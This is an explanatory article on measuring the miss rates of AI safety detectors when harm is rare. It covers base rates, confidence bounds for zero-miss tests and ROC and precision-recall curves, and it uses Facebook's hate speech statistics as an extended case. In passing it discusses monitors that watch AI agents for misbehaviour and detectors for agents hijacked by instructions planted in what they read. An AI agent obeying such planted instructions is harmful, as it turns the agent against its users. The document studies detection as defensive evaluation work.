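# False negative rates in AI safety evaluation when harmful outputs are rare

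## Error rates, base rates and the number of harms missed

In AI safety evaluation, a false negative is a harmful item that a detector lets through, such as a request for help building a weapon, a chatbot's reply that encourages self-harm, or a session in which an attacker has taken over an AI agent. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the number of misses divided by the total number of harmful items. When the harm is rare, this rate is easy to misread, because even a low rate leaves many misses if there is enough traffic. It is also hard to measure, because there are few examples for testing the detector.

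*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a filter, or guardrail, reads what a user sends to a language model, or what the model sends back, and allows or blocks it. The guardrail may be a small classifier trained for the job, a guard model (a language model tuned to sort text into safe and unsafe), or a general-purpose model working from a written policy. The same arithmetic applies to the errors of all three, and much of it comes from medicine, where doctors have long screened large populations for uncommon diseases.

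### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Most of the examples use one invented detector. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million responses a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful responses a day. The detector checks every response, misses 5% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones. Each response then falls into one of the four cells of a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix.

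| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,995 false positives (FP) | 9,949,005 true negatives (TN) | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 50,945 | 9,949,055 | 10,000,000 |

As in a medical test, "positive" means that harm is present. Each commonly used rate is the count in one cell, or the sum of two cells, divided by a total.

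| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | (TP + FN) / all items | 0.01% |
| False negative rate (miss rate) | FN / (TP + FN) | 5% |
| Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.5% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | about 1.9% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | about 0.0005% |
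| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | about 99.5% |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that a detector misses, and harmless items do not enter the calculation. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, so the two add up to one. Current safety work uses the same definition. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that watch other models for misbehaviour, divides the misses by all the misbehaviour in the test set. Jawad and colleagues write the rate as Pr(f = 0 | y = 1), the probability that the detector f passes an item given that the item is malicious.

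The false omission rate has the same numerator as the miss rate but a different denominator, and people easily confuse the two. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) works through data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. A measure based on a blood test flagged 489 of the 499 men who had a clinically significant cancer and missed ten, a miss rate of 2%. The test came back negative for 273 men in all, so the false omission rate was ten out of 273, or 3.7%. Nearly a quarter of the men in that group had the disease, and confusing the two rates would have caused only a small error. In the chatbot example they differ by a factor of about 10,000.

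### From a rate to a number of harms

The number of harms that get past a detector follows directly from the definitions:

harms missed = volume × prevalence × false negative rate

For the chatbot, the number of missed harms is 10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.05 = 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. This number is proportional to each of the three factors. If a developer halves its miss rate in a year when its traffic doubles, it misses as many harms per day at the end of the year as at the start. Halving the rate at which the model produces harmful text reduces missed harms as much as halving the detector's miss rate.

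A developer can usually read only one of the three factors, the volume, directly from its logs. Prevalence and the miss rate have to be estimated, and estimating prevalence often involves another imperfect detector whose errors then need correcting. An error in either estimate causes a proportional error in the calculated number of missed harms. If the true prevalence is one in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, the same detector with the same miss rate lets through 250 harmful responses a day instead of 50.

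Why not simply make the detector stricter? Many detectors produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, so an operator can lower the threshold and miss less. The price is false alarms. The prostate data give a feel for the exchange. At the cut-off behind the figures above, the test missed 2% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 84% of the men without one. Lowering the cut-off brought the misses down to 0.4% and the false alarms up to 97%. Raising it produced 28% misses and 43% false alarms. A miss rate quoted alone therefore tells a reader very little, because a detector that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. (Precision-recall curves and ROC curves plot the whole range of such trade-offs.)

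In the chatbot example, the detector already raises 49,995 false alarms a day. If each flag goes to a human reviewer, the reviewers read about 54 responses for every harmful one they find. If each flag blocks the response, about 50,000 harmless answers a day never reach users. Jawad and colleagues stress that a missed attack exposes the system behind the guardrail, while a wrongly blocked request mainly makes the product less useful. They therefore set a ceiling on the missed-attack rate and look for the written policy that lets through the most harmless traffic without exceeding it, rather than minimising the average error.

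### What prevalence changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose harmful responses become ten times rarer, so that the chatbot produces 100 a day instead of 1,000. The detector then misses five a day instead of 50, but its miss rate is still 5%. Rarity alone doesn't change the miss rate, which is calculated only from harmful responses, or the false positive rate, which is calculated only from harmless ones.

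Precision, the false omission rate and accuracy are calculated from both harmful and harmless items, so they change with the base rate. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to developing diagnostic tests, compares two populations of 1,000 people who take the same test, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% (a false positive rate of 20%). Where half the people have the condition, 82% of positive results and 89% of negative results are correct. Where one in twenty has it, the figures are 19% and 99%. The test misses one in ten people with the condition in both populations, but the false omission rate drops from about 11% to under 1%, which can be mistaken for a great improvement in safety.

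Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula for precision at any prevalence π:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

When π is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false positive rate is even smaller. People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy when they hear that a detector catches 95% of harmful responses and conclude that a flagged response is 95% likely to be harmful. In the chatbot example, the probability is 1.9%.

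Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven published evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, which are AI agents that obey instructions an attacker has planted in the material they read. In test sets that mixed attacks with ordinary sessions, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied the share. The researchers also trained their own detectors, one of which ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time, a respectable score. At a threshold fixed on the training data, and with attacks at 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. The same detector at the same threshold would, by the formula, have a precision of about 0.80 on a test set that is half attacks. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks also moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

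Some evaluators now report precision alongside the false negative rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a monitor can predict unethical behaviour from the first part of an agent's run, does so at an assumed prevalence of 8%. No model tested met its threshold of at most 25% missed and at least 70% precision, which the paper describes as lenient. The 8% is a proxy taken from the rate of malicious requests by users, and it is high for a rare harm. A monitor that just met the threshold at 8% prevalence would have a precision of roughly 0.3% at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

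Accuracy is the worst of these measures. A detector that flags nothing is right about all 9,999,000 harmless responses and wrong about the 1,000 harmful ones, so its accuracy is 99.99%. The working detector, which catches 950 harmful responses a day, has a lower accuracy of 99.5% because its false alarms also count as errors. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox, and it appears whenever one class vastly outnumbers the other.

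The false omission rate also hides the miss rate, and does so slightly more effectively. For rare harms it is approximately prevalence × miss rate, here 0.0001 × 0.05, so it is low mainly because prevalence is low. A detector that flags nothing has a false omission rate of 0.01%, so a company that had switched its detector off could truthfully announce that 99.99% of the responses it let through were harmless. With the working detector, the figure is 99.9995%. Both figures sound nearly perfect to a casual reader, but the miss rate is 100% in the first case and 5% in the second.

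### Why ten positives are not enough

The 5% figure has so far been an assumption. In practice, evaluators have to measure it, and the precision of their estimate depends on the number of harmful items in the test, not the total number of items. An evaluator who draws 100,000 of the chatbot's responses at random and has people label every one should expect about ten harmful responses, though the number could easily be six or fourteen by chance.

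Suppose a test set contains ten harmful outputs and the detector catches them all. The measured miss rate is 0%. The standard error bar, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), has a width proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the measured miss rate and n is the number of harmful outputs. When p is zero, the width is also zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on small benchmarks, warns that this behaviour near 0% and 100% falsely suggests certainty. It discusses alternatives, including intervals designed for counts of successes and failures.

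An exact bound for the case of zero misses takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the true miss rate, and suppose the harmful examples are independent of each other. The detector catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which a perfect score would be so lucky as to happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

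If a detector catches all n harmful examples in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any miss rate above this bound would produce at least one miss in more than 95% of such tests. For ten examples, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(0.1), or about 26%. A detector that misses a quarter of all harmful responses could therefore still catch all ten, and one that misses a fifth would do so about one time in nine.

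Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this rule to fellow surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. They recommend it for samples above 30. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact version for small drug trials and repeat the statistician Thomas Louis's warning that zero false negatives in a diagnostic test can lead to unreasonable optimism, especially when the sample is small.

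The bounds for the chatbot are as follows. The last two columns show how many random responses people would have to label to find that many harmful ones, and how many harms would go undetected each day if the true rate equaled the bound.

| Harmful examples, none missed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Random responses to label | Harms missed per day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 100,000 | 259 |
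| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 300,000 | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1 million | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 3 million | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 30 million | 1 |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence requires at least 2,995 cases, with no errors among them. The paper deals with false alarms on human-written documents, but the same calculation applies to missed harms. For the chatbot, finding 2,995 harmful examples would mean labelling about three full days of traffic by hand.

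When a test does find misses, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. The bound is the true miss rate at which a test would produce that few misses or fewer only 5% of the time. One miss in ten gives a measured rate of 10% and an upper bound of about 39%. Jawad and colleagues use this bound to certify their guardrails, and they count only malicious examples in the sample size, so adding harmless examples to the test would not tighten the bound.

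If the test were repeated many times at the same size, upper bounds calculated this way would be at or above the true miss rate at least 95% of the time. The 95% describes the method, so it does not mean that the miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 26%. The method also assumes that the tester fixed the size of the test in advance. A tester who keeps adding examples until the result looks good needs a different procedure.

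Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in safety testing. *Two Conformal Constructions* gives common authorship and a common "prompt lineage" as possible reasons. If a tester writes 300 attack prompts by rewording the same three tricks, the prompts provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and a detector that has learned those tricks will catch them all. The 1% bound in the table would then be invalid.

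Rarity also makes prevalence hard to estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability that a model produces harmful output. In one experiment, sampling produced no harmful output, and the lower end of the interval was zero. That result is consistent with a model that never produces harm and with one that does so too rarely for the sample to show. Prevalence and the false negative rate, the two unknown factors in the count of missed harms, can therefore both be very uncertain at the same time.

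Some statisticians would use outside knowledge here. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test had already screened 13,000 newborns without a single positive. From those results alone, the 95% limits on the false positive rate were zero and 3 in 13,000, so the chance that Casey was ill ranged from 100% down to 1.7%, which was too wide a range to be much use to the parents or the doctor. The three researchers instead started from a prior, a distribution stating what they believed about the false positive rate before seeing any results, with a mean of one in 1,000. The 13,000 negative results moved the mean to one in 14,000. That gave a 5.3% chance that Casey was ill, and Casey turned out to be healthy.

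Smith and colleagues note that the method also works for false negative rates. They treat the prior as r misses in n earlier trials and add the new results. With a prior worth one miss in 20 trials, ten harmful responses without a miss give an expected miss rate of 1/30, or 3.3%. With a prior worth one miss in two trials, the same ten responses give 1/12, or 8.3%. The answer depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. That may be acceptable in a clinic that needs a usable number to make a decision today. It is harder to accept when a developer makes a safety claim about its own product, because the reader has no particular reason to share the developer's prior. In that case, it seems better to publish the upper bound.

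Neither kind of interval corrects for labeling errors. If the people or models labeling the test responses overlook the same subtle harms as the detector, those harms count as true negatives, and the measured miss rate is too low at any sample size. When a medical study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for reviewers, similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

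### Which positives the test contains

Because random sampling yields so few harmful items, evaluators commonly collect or write them on purpose. This provides enough items to estimate a miss rate, but the rate on the test set equals the rate in use only if the harmful items in the test set are like those that occur in use.

Medical researchers disagree about how far a test's sensitivity carries over from one population to another. Monaghan and colleagues advise treating sensitivity as stable for practical purposes, though they grant that study design and population can shift it. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) argue that the conditions for this stability are rarely met. Most diseases come in degrees and every measurement has some error, so a small error can make a test miss patients who are just past the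 line between healthy and ill. Where the disease is rarer, a larger share of the ill tend to be close to that line, so a test developed among sicker people typically has a lower sensitivity there.

In their simulations, with prevalence fixed at 20%, a test had a sensitivity of 85% when people's values spread smoothly across the dividing line, and 98% when the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups. The miss rate was therefore 15% in the first case and 2% in the second. There is also some evidence from practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

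Prevalence does not change the miss rate by itself, but whatever makes harm rarer in one setting may also make it milder, vaguer or better hidden. Harmful text surely comes in degrees too. A test set full of blatant requests resembles the study with two separate groups, while ordinary conversation, with its hints and half-serious questions, resembles the smooth spread. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a doctor reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The report that compared hospital patients with unrelated controls found a sensitivity of 97%, and the one that sampled the general population found 72%. At the corresponding miss rates of 3% and 28%, the detector in the chatbot example would let through 30 or 280 of the 1,000 harmful responses produced each day.

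### Three complaints that sound alike

A critic who writes that a safety detector "misses a lot" may be referring to the number of harmful responses it misses rather than its miss rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 3.65 billion responses a year, of which 365,000 are harmful. A detector with an accurately measured miss rate of 5% would let 18,250 of those through. Reducing that number would take a better detector, a model that produces less harm, or another safeguard behind the first. A more careful study would not reduce it, because the published miss rate is already accurate.

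The complaint may instead be that the published figure is not a miss rate. It could be accuracy, or the share of unflagged items that are harmless, and either can exceed 99.9% while the detector misses most harmful items. The reader still needs the number of harmful items that the detector missed. Finding it requires searching the unflagged responses, and in the example only one in 199,000 of those is harmful.

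The figure may instead be a genuine miss rate that rests on weak evidence, such as ten harmful examples, or a thousand that are much cruder than anything real users write. Testing on more and better examples would address this, and might show that the rate is worse than the developer thought or that it is fine. These criticisms can apply together, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a large count of missed harms does not show that anyone measured the rate badly.

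These counts give every harmful response equal weight. Fifty misses a day could be fifty insults, or 49 insults and a workable recipe for a nerve agent. An overall miss rate can also hide a much higher rate for the most serious harms. Suppose that ten of the chatbot's 1,000 daily harmful responses are grave, and that the detector misses five of these and 45 of the other 990. The overall miss rate is still 5%, but the rate for grave responses is 50%. An evaluator trying to measure that second rate from a random sample would find one grave response in every million responses.

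## Facebook's hate speech figures: what a 97% detection rate left out

Facebook has published statistics on its moderation of hate speech since May 2018. One of them rose from 23.6% to over 97% in four years, and many people mistook it for recall, the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught. Internal estimates that became public in 2021 put the share of hate speech removed at about 3–5%, which implies a miss rate of 95% or more. Facebook preferred a third figure, the share of content views on the site that were views of hate speech, which was about one in 2,000. All three figures may well have been accurate, since they measured different quantities.

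### The proactive rate

In 2016 Facebook removed hate speech mostly because users had reported it. The company then built classifiers to look for such posts without waiting for a report, and it wanted a number that would track their progress. Schultz (2018), in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, gave the reasoning when the first enforcement report came out. He was the company's vice president of analytics, and he argued that finding bad content before anyone reports it directly reduces the harm to users. Facebook calls the measure the proactive rate:

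proactive rate = removed hate speech that Facebook found before a user reported it / all removed hate speech

In *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, Kantor reports a proactive rate of 23.6% for the last quarter of 2017 and about 95% in late 2020. The rate reached 96.7% in the first quarter of 2021, according to a Bloomberg article in the Daily Maverick, and over 97% by that October. A post counts as proactively detected if Facebook's systems found it first, even if a human reviewer then decided to remove it.

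The proactive rate is the share of removed posts that the platform found before any user did, so it leaves out hateful posts that were never removed. Two platforms with a million hateful posts each could both have a rate of 97%, even if one removed 50,000 posts, having found 48,500 of them first, and the other removed 900,000, having found 873,000 first. The first platform would have missed 95% of the hate speech and the second 10%.

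Small changes of wording made the figure sound much stronger. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that an AI rather than a person did more than 95% of the company's hate speech removals. He used the right denominator, the posts Facebook removed, but the figure measured how often Facebook found those posts before users reported them, not how often an AI removed them. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, a history of the company's conduct in that country, Kissane collects news stories from 2020 that present the figure as a share of all hate speech on Facebook. According to one, about 95% of it "gets caught by algorithms before anyone can report it".

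### Grading a detector on its own catches

Medical researchers call the underlying error verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test came back positive. Most of the ill patients whom the first test missed then remain undiagnosed, so the first test looks more sensitive than it is. On a social network, the definitive test is human review, and reviewers mostly read posts that a detector has flagged or a user has reported.

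In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 100 are hateful. A detector flags 20 posts, of which 18 are hateful. Users report six hateful posts that the detector missed. Reviewers read all 26 and confirm 24 as hateful. If the company grades the detector on those 24, its recall appears to be 75% (18/24) and its miss rate 25%. The true miss rate is 82%, because the detector caught only 18 of the 100 hateful posts. The 75% is also the proactive rate, the share of confirmed hateful posts that the detector found before users reported them.

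If users reported only two hateful posts instead of six, the proactive rate would rise to 18/20, or 90%, even though the same detector would still miss 82% of hateful posts. With no user reports, the rate would be 100%.

Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) reports that in 2019 the company deliberately made it harder for users to report posts, which left more for its systems to find first. One author of an internal report conceded that "we may have moved the needle too far", and a spokesman said that Facebook had since removed some of the hurdles. The company also cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that these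 changes inflated the technology's apparent success in the public statistics. Better detection surely explains part of the rise too, as Facebook said that it proactively removed 15 times as much hate speech in 2020 as in 2017, but the proactive rate alone doesn't show how much.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the posts that nobody flagged. In the example, 76 of the 9,974 unread posts are hateful. Reviewers who read a random tenth of the unread posts should find seven or eight hateful ones, and multiplying by ten gives an unbiased estimate of the total. The estimate is rough because the sample contains so few hateful posts, and chance could easily make it 50 or 110.

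### A random sample of views

Facebook already labelled random samples for another purpose. Since 2018 it had described what it calls prevalence as its main measure of success. The word has a special sense here. It means the share of content views, not of items, that showed violating content after moderation had had whatever effect it had:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated views of all content

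According to Meta, as the company has been called since October 2021, staff sample views from across Facebook, and reviewers label the content in each one, whether or not the detectors flagged it. Because the sample consists of views, a post that a million people saw is a million times more likely to be included than a post that one person saw. The measure excludes private messages but covers the parts of the service that account for over 90% of views.

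Kantor gives the first figure for hate speech, 0.10–0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020. By the second quarter of 2021 it had fallen to about 0.05%. At that rate, a person who looks at 200 pieces of content a day would see one hateful post every ten days on average.

Because a random sample contains so few violations, for some kinds of violation Meta samples more heavily where they are more common, such as in groups. It publishes its estimates as 95% confidence ranges or, for the rarest violations, only as an upper limit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) extends this idea by using a model's scores to steer the daily sample towards risky and widely seen content, while keeping the estimate unbiased.

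Such a design works if every view has a known chance of selection and the analyst corrects for it. A view with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten views, and one with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000. Hate speech that the model fails to recognise enters the sample less often but is given more weight. These misses therefore widen the margin of error without biasing the estimate downward. Weighting cannot correct for labelling errors.

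### The internal estimates

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to journalists and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. One of her eight complaints alleged that Facebook had misled investors by boasting of its proactive rate while removing very little hate speech.

According to Ars Technica, Facebook's staff ran the detectors on a sample of posts, had people check the results, and used the fraction caught to estimate how much the detectors missed across the platform. This method estimates recall directly, which neither the proactive rate nor prevalence does.

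| Estimate | Share reached | Implied miss rate | What it counts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's note, mid-2019, in Fox Business | 2% | 98% | Views of hate speech | Automated removal |
| The same note, as Kissane quotes it | about 2% | about 98% | Hate speech "on the platform" | "Take action" |
| Research team, March 2021, in Fox Business | 3–5% | 95–97% | Views of hate speech | Automated removal |
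| Apparently the same work, as Kissane quotes it | under 5%, perhaps 3% | over 95% | Hate speech posted | Deletion |
| Afghanistan, in Kissane | 0.23% | 99.77% | Hate speech | "Action rate" |

The last two rows for the global platform appear to describe the same work, because both give 0.6% for violence and incitement. The engineer doubted that Facebook could raise its detection rate above 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. A rate of 10–20% would still have left 80–90% undetected.

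Counting views and counting posts can give quite different results. Suppose two hateful posts would each draw 1,000 views, and Facebook removes one after 100 views but leaves the other up. It has removed half the posts, but the removed post received only 100 of the 1,100 views, or 9%. A post blocked before anyone sees it gets no views, so a calculation based only on views would not count that detection. A detector that catches mostly viral posts will have a higher detection rate by views than by posts. It is unclear from Ars Technica's account how Facebook's researchers handled this, so the two sets of figures, though close, may hide a real difference.

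The disagreement about what the figure covers matters more. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Bloomberg that the figure of 5% or less counted only automatic removals. It excluded posts that Facebook demoted (showed to fewer people) and posts that it took down after human review. Kissane's calculation assumes that the 5% covers everything Facebook removed. In her example, 100 of 2,000 hateful posts come down, about 95 of them automatically. If Stone was right, the true total was higher. If reviewers had removed three times as much as the automatic systems did, for example, Facebook would have removed up to 20% of hate speech, and its overall miss rate for removal would still have been at least 80%.

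One internal author thought Facebook's usual method of automatic removal would never "make much of a dent". The method was to label 100,000 pieces of content, train a classifier on them and delete automatically at 95% precision. A threshold strict enough for 19 out of 20 deletions to be correct leaves up every post the classifier is less sure about, which is evidently most hate speech. The missed violations also weakened Facebook's other penalties. A data scientist pointed out in 2020 that because Facebook missed 95% of violations, a group might have to break the rules 100 times before it collected the five strikes that count against it.

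### How the three figures fit together

A hypothetical quarter shows how they can all be true at once. Users publish one million hateful posts and, for simplicity, each gets 50 views, whether or not Facebook later removes it.

- The automatic systems delete 40,000 posts, or 4% of the total.
- Human reviewers remove another 60,000. The systems had flagged 57,000 of these first, and users had reported the other 3,000.
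- The proactive rate is therefore 97,000 out of 100,000, or 97%.
- The million posts draw 50 million views. If people view 100 billion pieces of content in the quarter, prevalence is 0.05%.

The miss rate is 96% for automatic removal and 90% for removal of any kind. A reader could not calculate either rate from the 97% and 0.05% figures alone.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook responded in October 2021. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of this work, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress and argued that critics were wrong to look only at removals. He explained that Facebook removes a post only when it is confident that the post is hate speech, since a lower bar would also catch people who describe their own experience of hate speech or condemn it. When the systems are less sure, they may send the post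 to a reviewer or show it to fewer people. Facebook may also stop recommending pages, groups and people that regularly post such material.

Rosen accepted the main criticism of the proactive rate, writing that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He said the rate was meant to show how well the technology found content before users did. Facebook judged itself by prevalence, he said, both internally and in public, and prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters. He credited improved AI systems with a significant part of that fall. He also said that outside experts had broadly endorsed the company's metrics and that Facebook had committed to an independent audit by the accounting firm EY.

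Much of Rosen's argument is fair. A hateful post that Facebook demotes does less harm than one it promotes, and a system that demotes a post has in a sense detected it. The miss rate must be lower at the threshold for demotion than at the threshold for deletion, perhaps much lower. The timing also supports his argument. If automatic removal reached only 3–5% of hate speech in March 2021, it is unlikely to have halved prevalence over the surrounding months, so something else probably caused most of the decline.

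Outsiders could not check whether demotion was the explanation, because Facebook declined to tell Bloomberg what share of hate speech it demoted. Kissane quotes one document that counts against the company, *A first look at the minimum integrity holdout*. In a holdout test, a company withholds a feature from some users and compares what they see with what everyone else sees. If this was such a test, its result should reflect demotion as well as removal. The document describes the effect on hate speech as small "in many language-country pairs", probably about 3%. Only a few lines of the document are public, and they do not cover the whole platform, so this evidence is only suggestive.

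Prevalence also cannot substitute for the detector's recall. It can fall because people post less hate speech, because the feed shows more family photographs, or because a ranking change shows political arguments to fewer people. In the invented quarter, halving the views of each hateful post would halve prevalence to 0.025%, with the same million posts and the same 900,000 left up. Prevalence also includes views that don't result from detector misses. Facebook (2019) lists four reasons why people see violating content, and prevalence combines them all: the company found it too late, the review took time, a reviewer made a mistake, or nobody detected or reported it. Prevalence is similar to a false omission rate that counts views instead of items, so it can be tiny while the miss rate is above 90%.

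Schultz's original formula for harm multiplied the number of views by the impact of each view. Prevalence counts only views, so a view of a slur counts the same as a view of a call to burn down a village. A global average also hides low enforcement in places such as Afghanistan, where Facebook acted on 0.23% of hate speech.

Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers label content. When Meta changed its reviewers' training and workflow, the measured prevalence of several kinds of content rose. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the example of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, where prevalence appeared to rise by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, for this reason. A similar change could also make prevalence appear to fall by the same amount.

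### Reporting since January 2025

Meta now publishes its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* twice a year. For what Meta currently calls hateful conduct, the report covers prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. In December 2025 the company added an overall figure for precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook for the first half of 2026. Reviewers estimate it from a sample of content Meta has already acted on, so it does not measure misses either, and the report still does not include recall.

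Meta's figures have been harder to compare with earlier ones since January 2025, when the company set out to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it now relies more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. It also switched off automated systems that made too many errors and raised the thresholds of others, which tends to increase the miss rate.

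Meta acted on 22.1 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform*. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports 3.4 million for the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018. The proactive rate can also drop under such a policy even if the detectors work as well as before, because the company has chosen to let users find more of the content first.

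Meta nevertheless reported that prevalence had stayed largely the same for most kinds of violation. One possible explanation is that automatic removal had never reached much of what people saw, as the leaked estimates suggest, so cutting it back made little difference. Another is that Meta had rewritten its hate speech policy. Engadget notes that the new rules permit some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. If reviewers no longer label such a post as a violation, it isn't counted in the prevalence figure and wouldn't be counted as a miss either. SMEX argues on similar grounds that the stable figures probably do not reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms. Meta also said in March 2026 that it would begin using AI tools to help measure prevalence, which again changes how the figure is produced.

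The dispute resurfaced in June 2026. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) covers a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that threats against US lawmakers and racist and gendered abuse had jumped after Meta eased its moderation. A Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". Both claims can be true. Suppose views of comments addressed to politicians make up 0.1% of all views on Facebook, and the abusive share of those views doubles from 5% to 10%. Prevalence across the platform would rise by 0.005 percentage points, too little to show reliably in a figure that Meta publishes to the nearest hundredth of a point.

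## Precision-recall curves and ROC curves: safety detectors that reason before they answer

Facebook set its threshold for automatic deletion so high that most hate speech scored below it. Two kinds of graph show how much harm a detector would catch, and how many false alarms it would raise, as the threshold changes. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. When harm is rare, the same detector can look very different on the two graphs. The choice of graph matters for a newer kind of detector, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it classifies a text. Reasoning usually makes such a detector more accurate on average, but can also cause it to miss more harm when the operator allows few false alarms.

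### From a ranking to a curve

Both curves need a detector that gives each item a score. An evaluator sorts the items by score, lowers the threshold past one item at a time and recalculates the rates at each step. Suppose a test set contains ten responses, two of them harmful, and the detector ranks the harmful ones second and fifth.

| Items flagged | Newest item | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
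|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 2 | Harmful | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | Harmless | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | Harmless | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 5 | Harmful | 100% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 10 | Harmless | 100% | 100% | 20% |

On the ROC plot, each harmful item moves the curve up and each harmless one moves it to the right. The area under the curve is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Here the detector ranks 12 of the 16 such pairs correctly, so the area is 0.75. The area also equals one minus the average of the false positive rates at the two harmful items' scores (12.5% and 37.5%).

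The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average of the precision at each harmful item's score. In the example, that is the average of 50% and 40%, or 0.45.

If each harmless response now stands for 100 similar ones, the test set holds two harmful responses and 800 harmless ones. The ROC area is still 0.75, because the share of harmless responses ranked above each harmful one has not changed. The two precision values drop to 1 in 101 and 2 in 302, and the precision-recall area falls from 0.45 to less than 0.01.

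A detector that scores items at random has an ROC area of 0.5, since a harmful item is as likely to score above a harmless one as below it. At any threshold, the items it flags are a random sample, so its precision and its precision-recall area both equal the prevalence of harmful items. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this baseline as P/(P + N), where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives. The baseline is 0.5 for a balanced test set and 0.09 for one with ten negatives to each positive. A precision-recall area of 0.45 is therefore worse than guessing on the first set but about five times the baseline on the second, so areas from test sets with different prevalence are not comparable.

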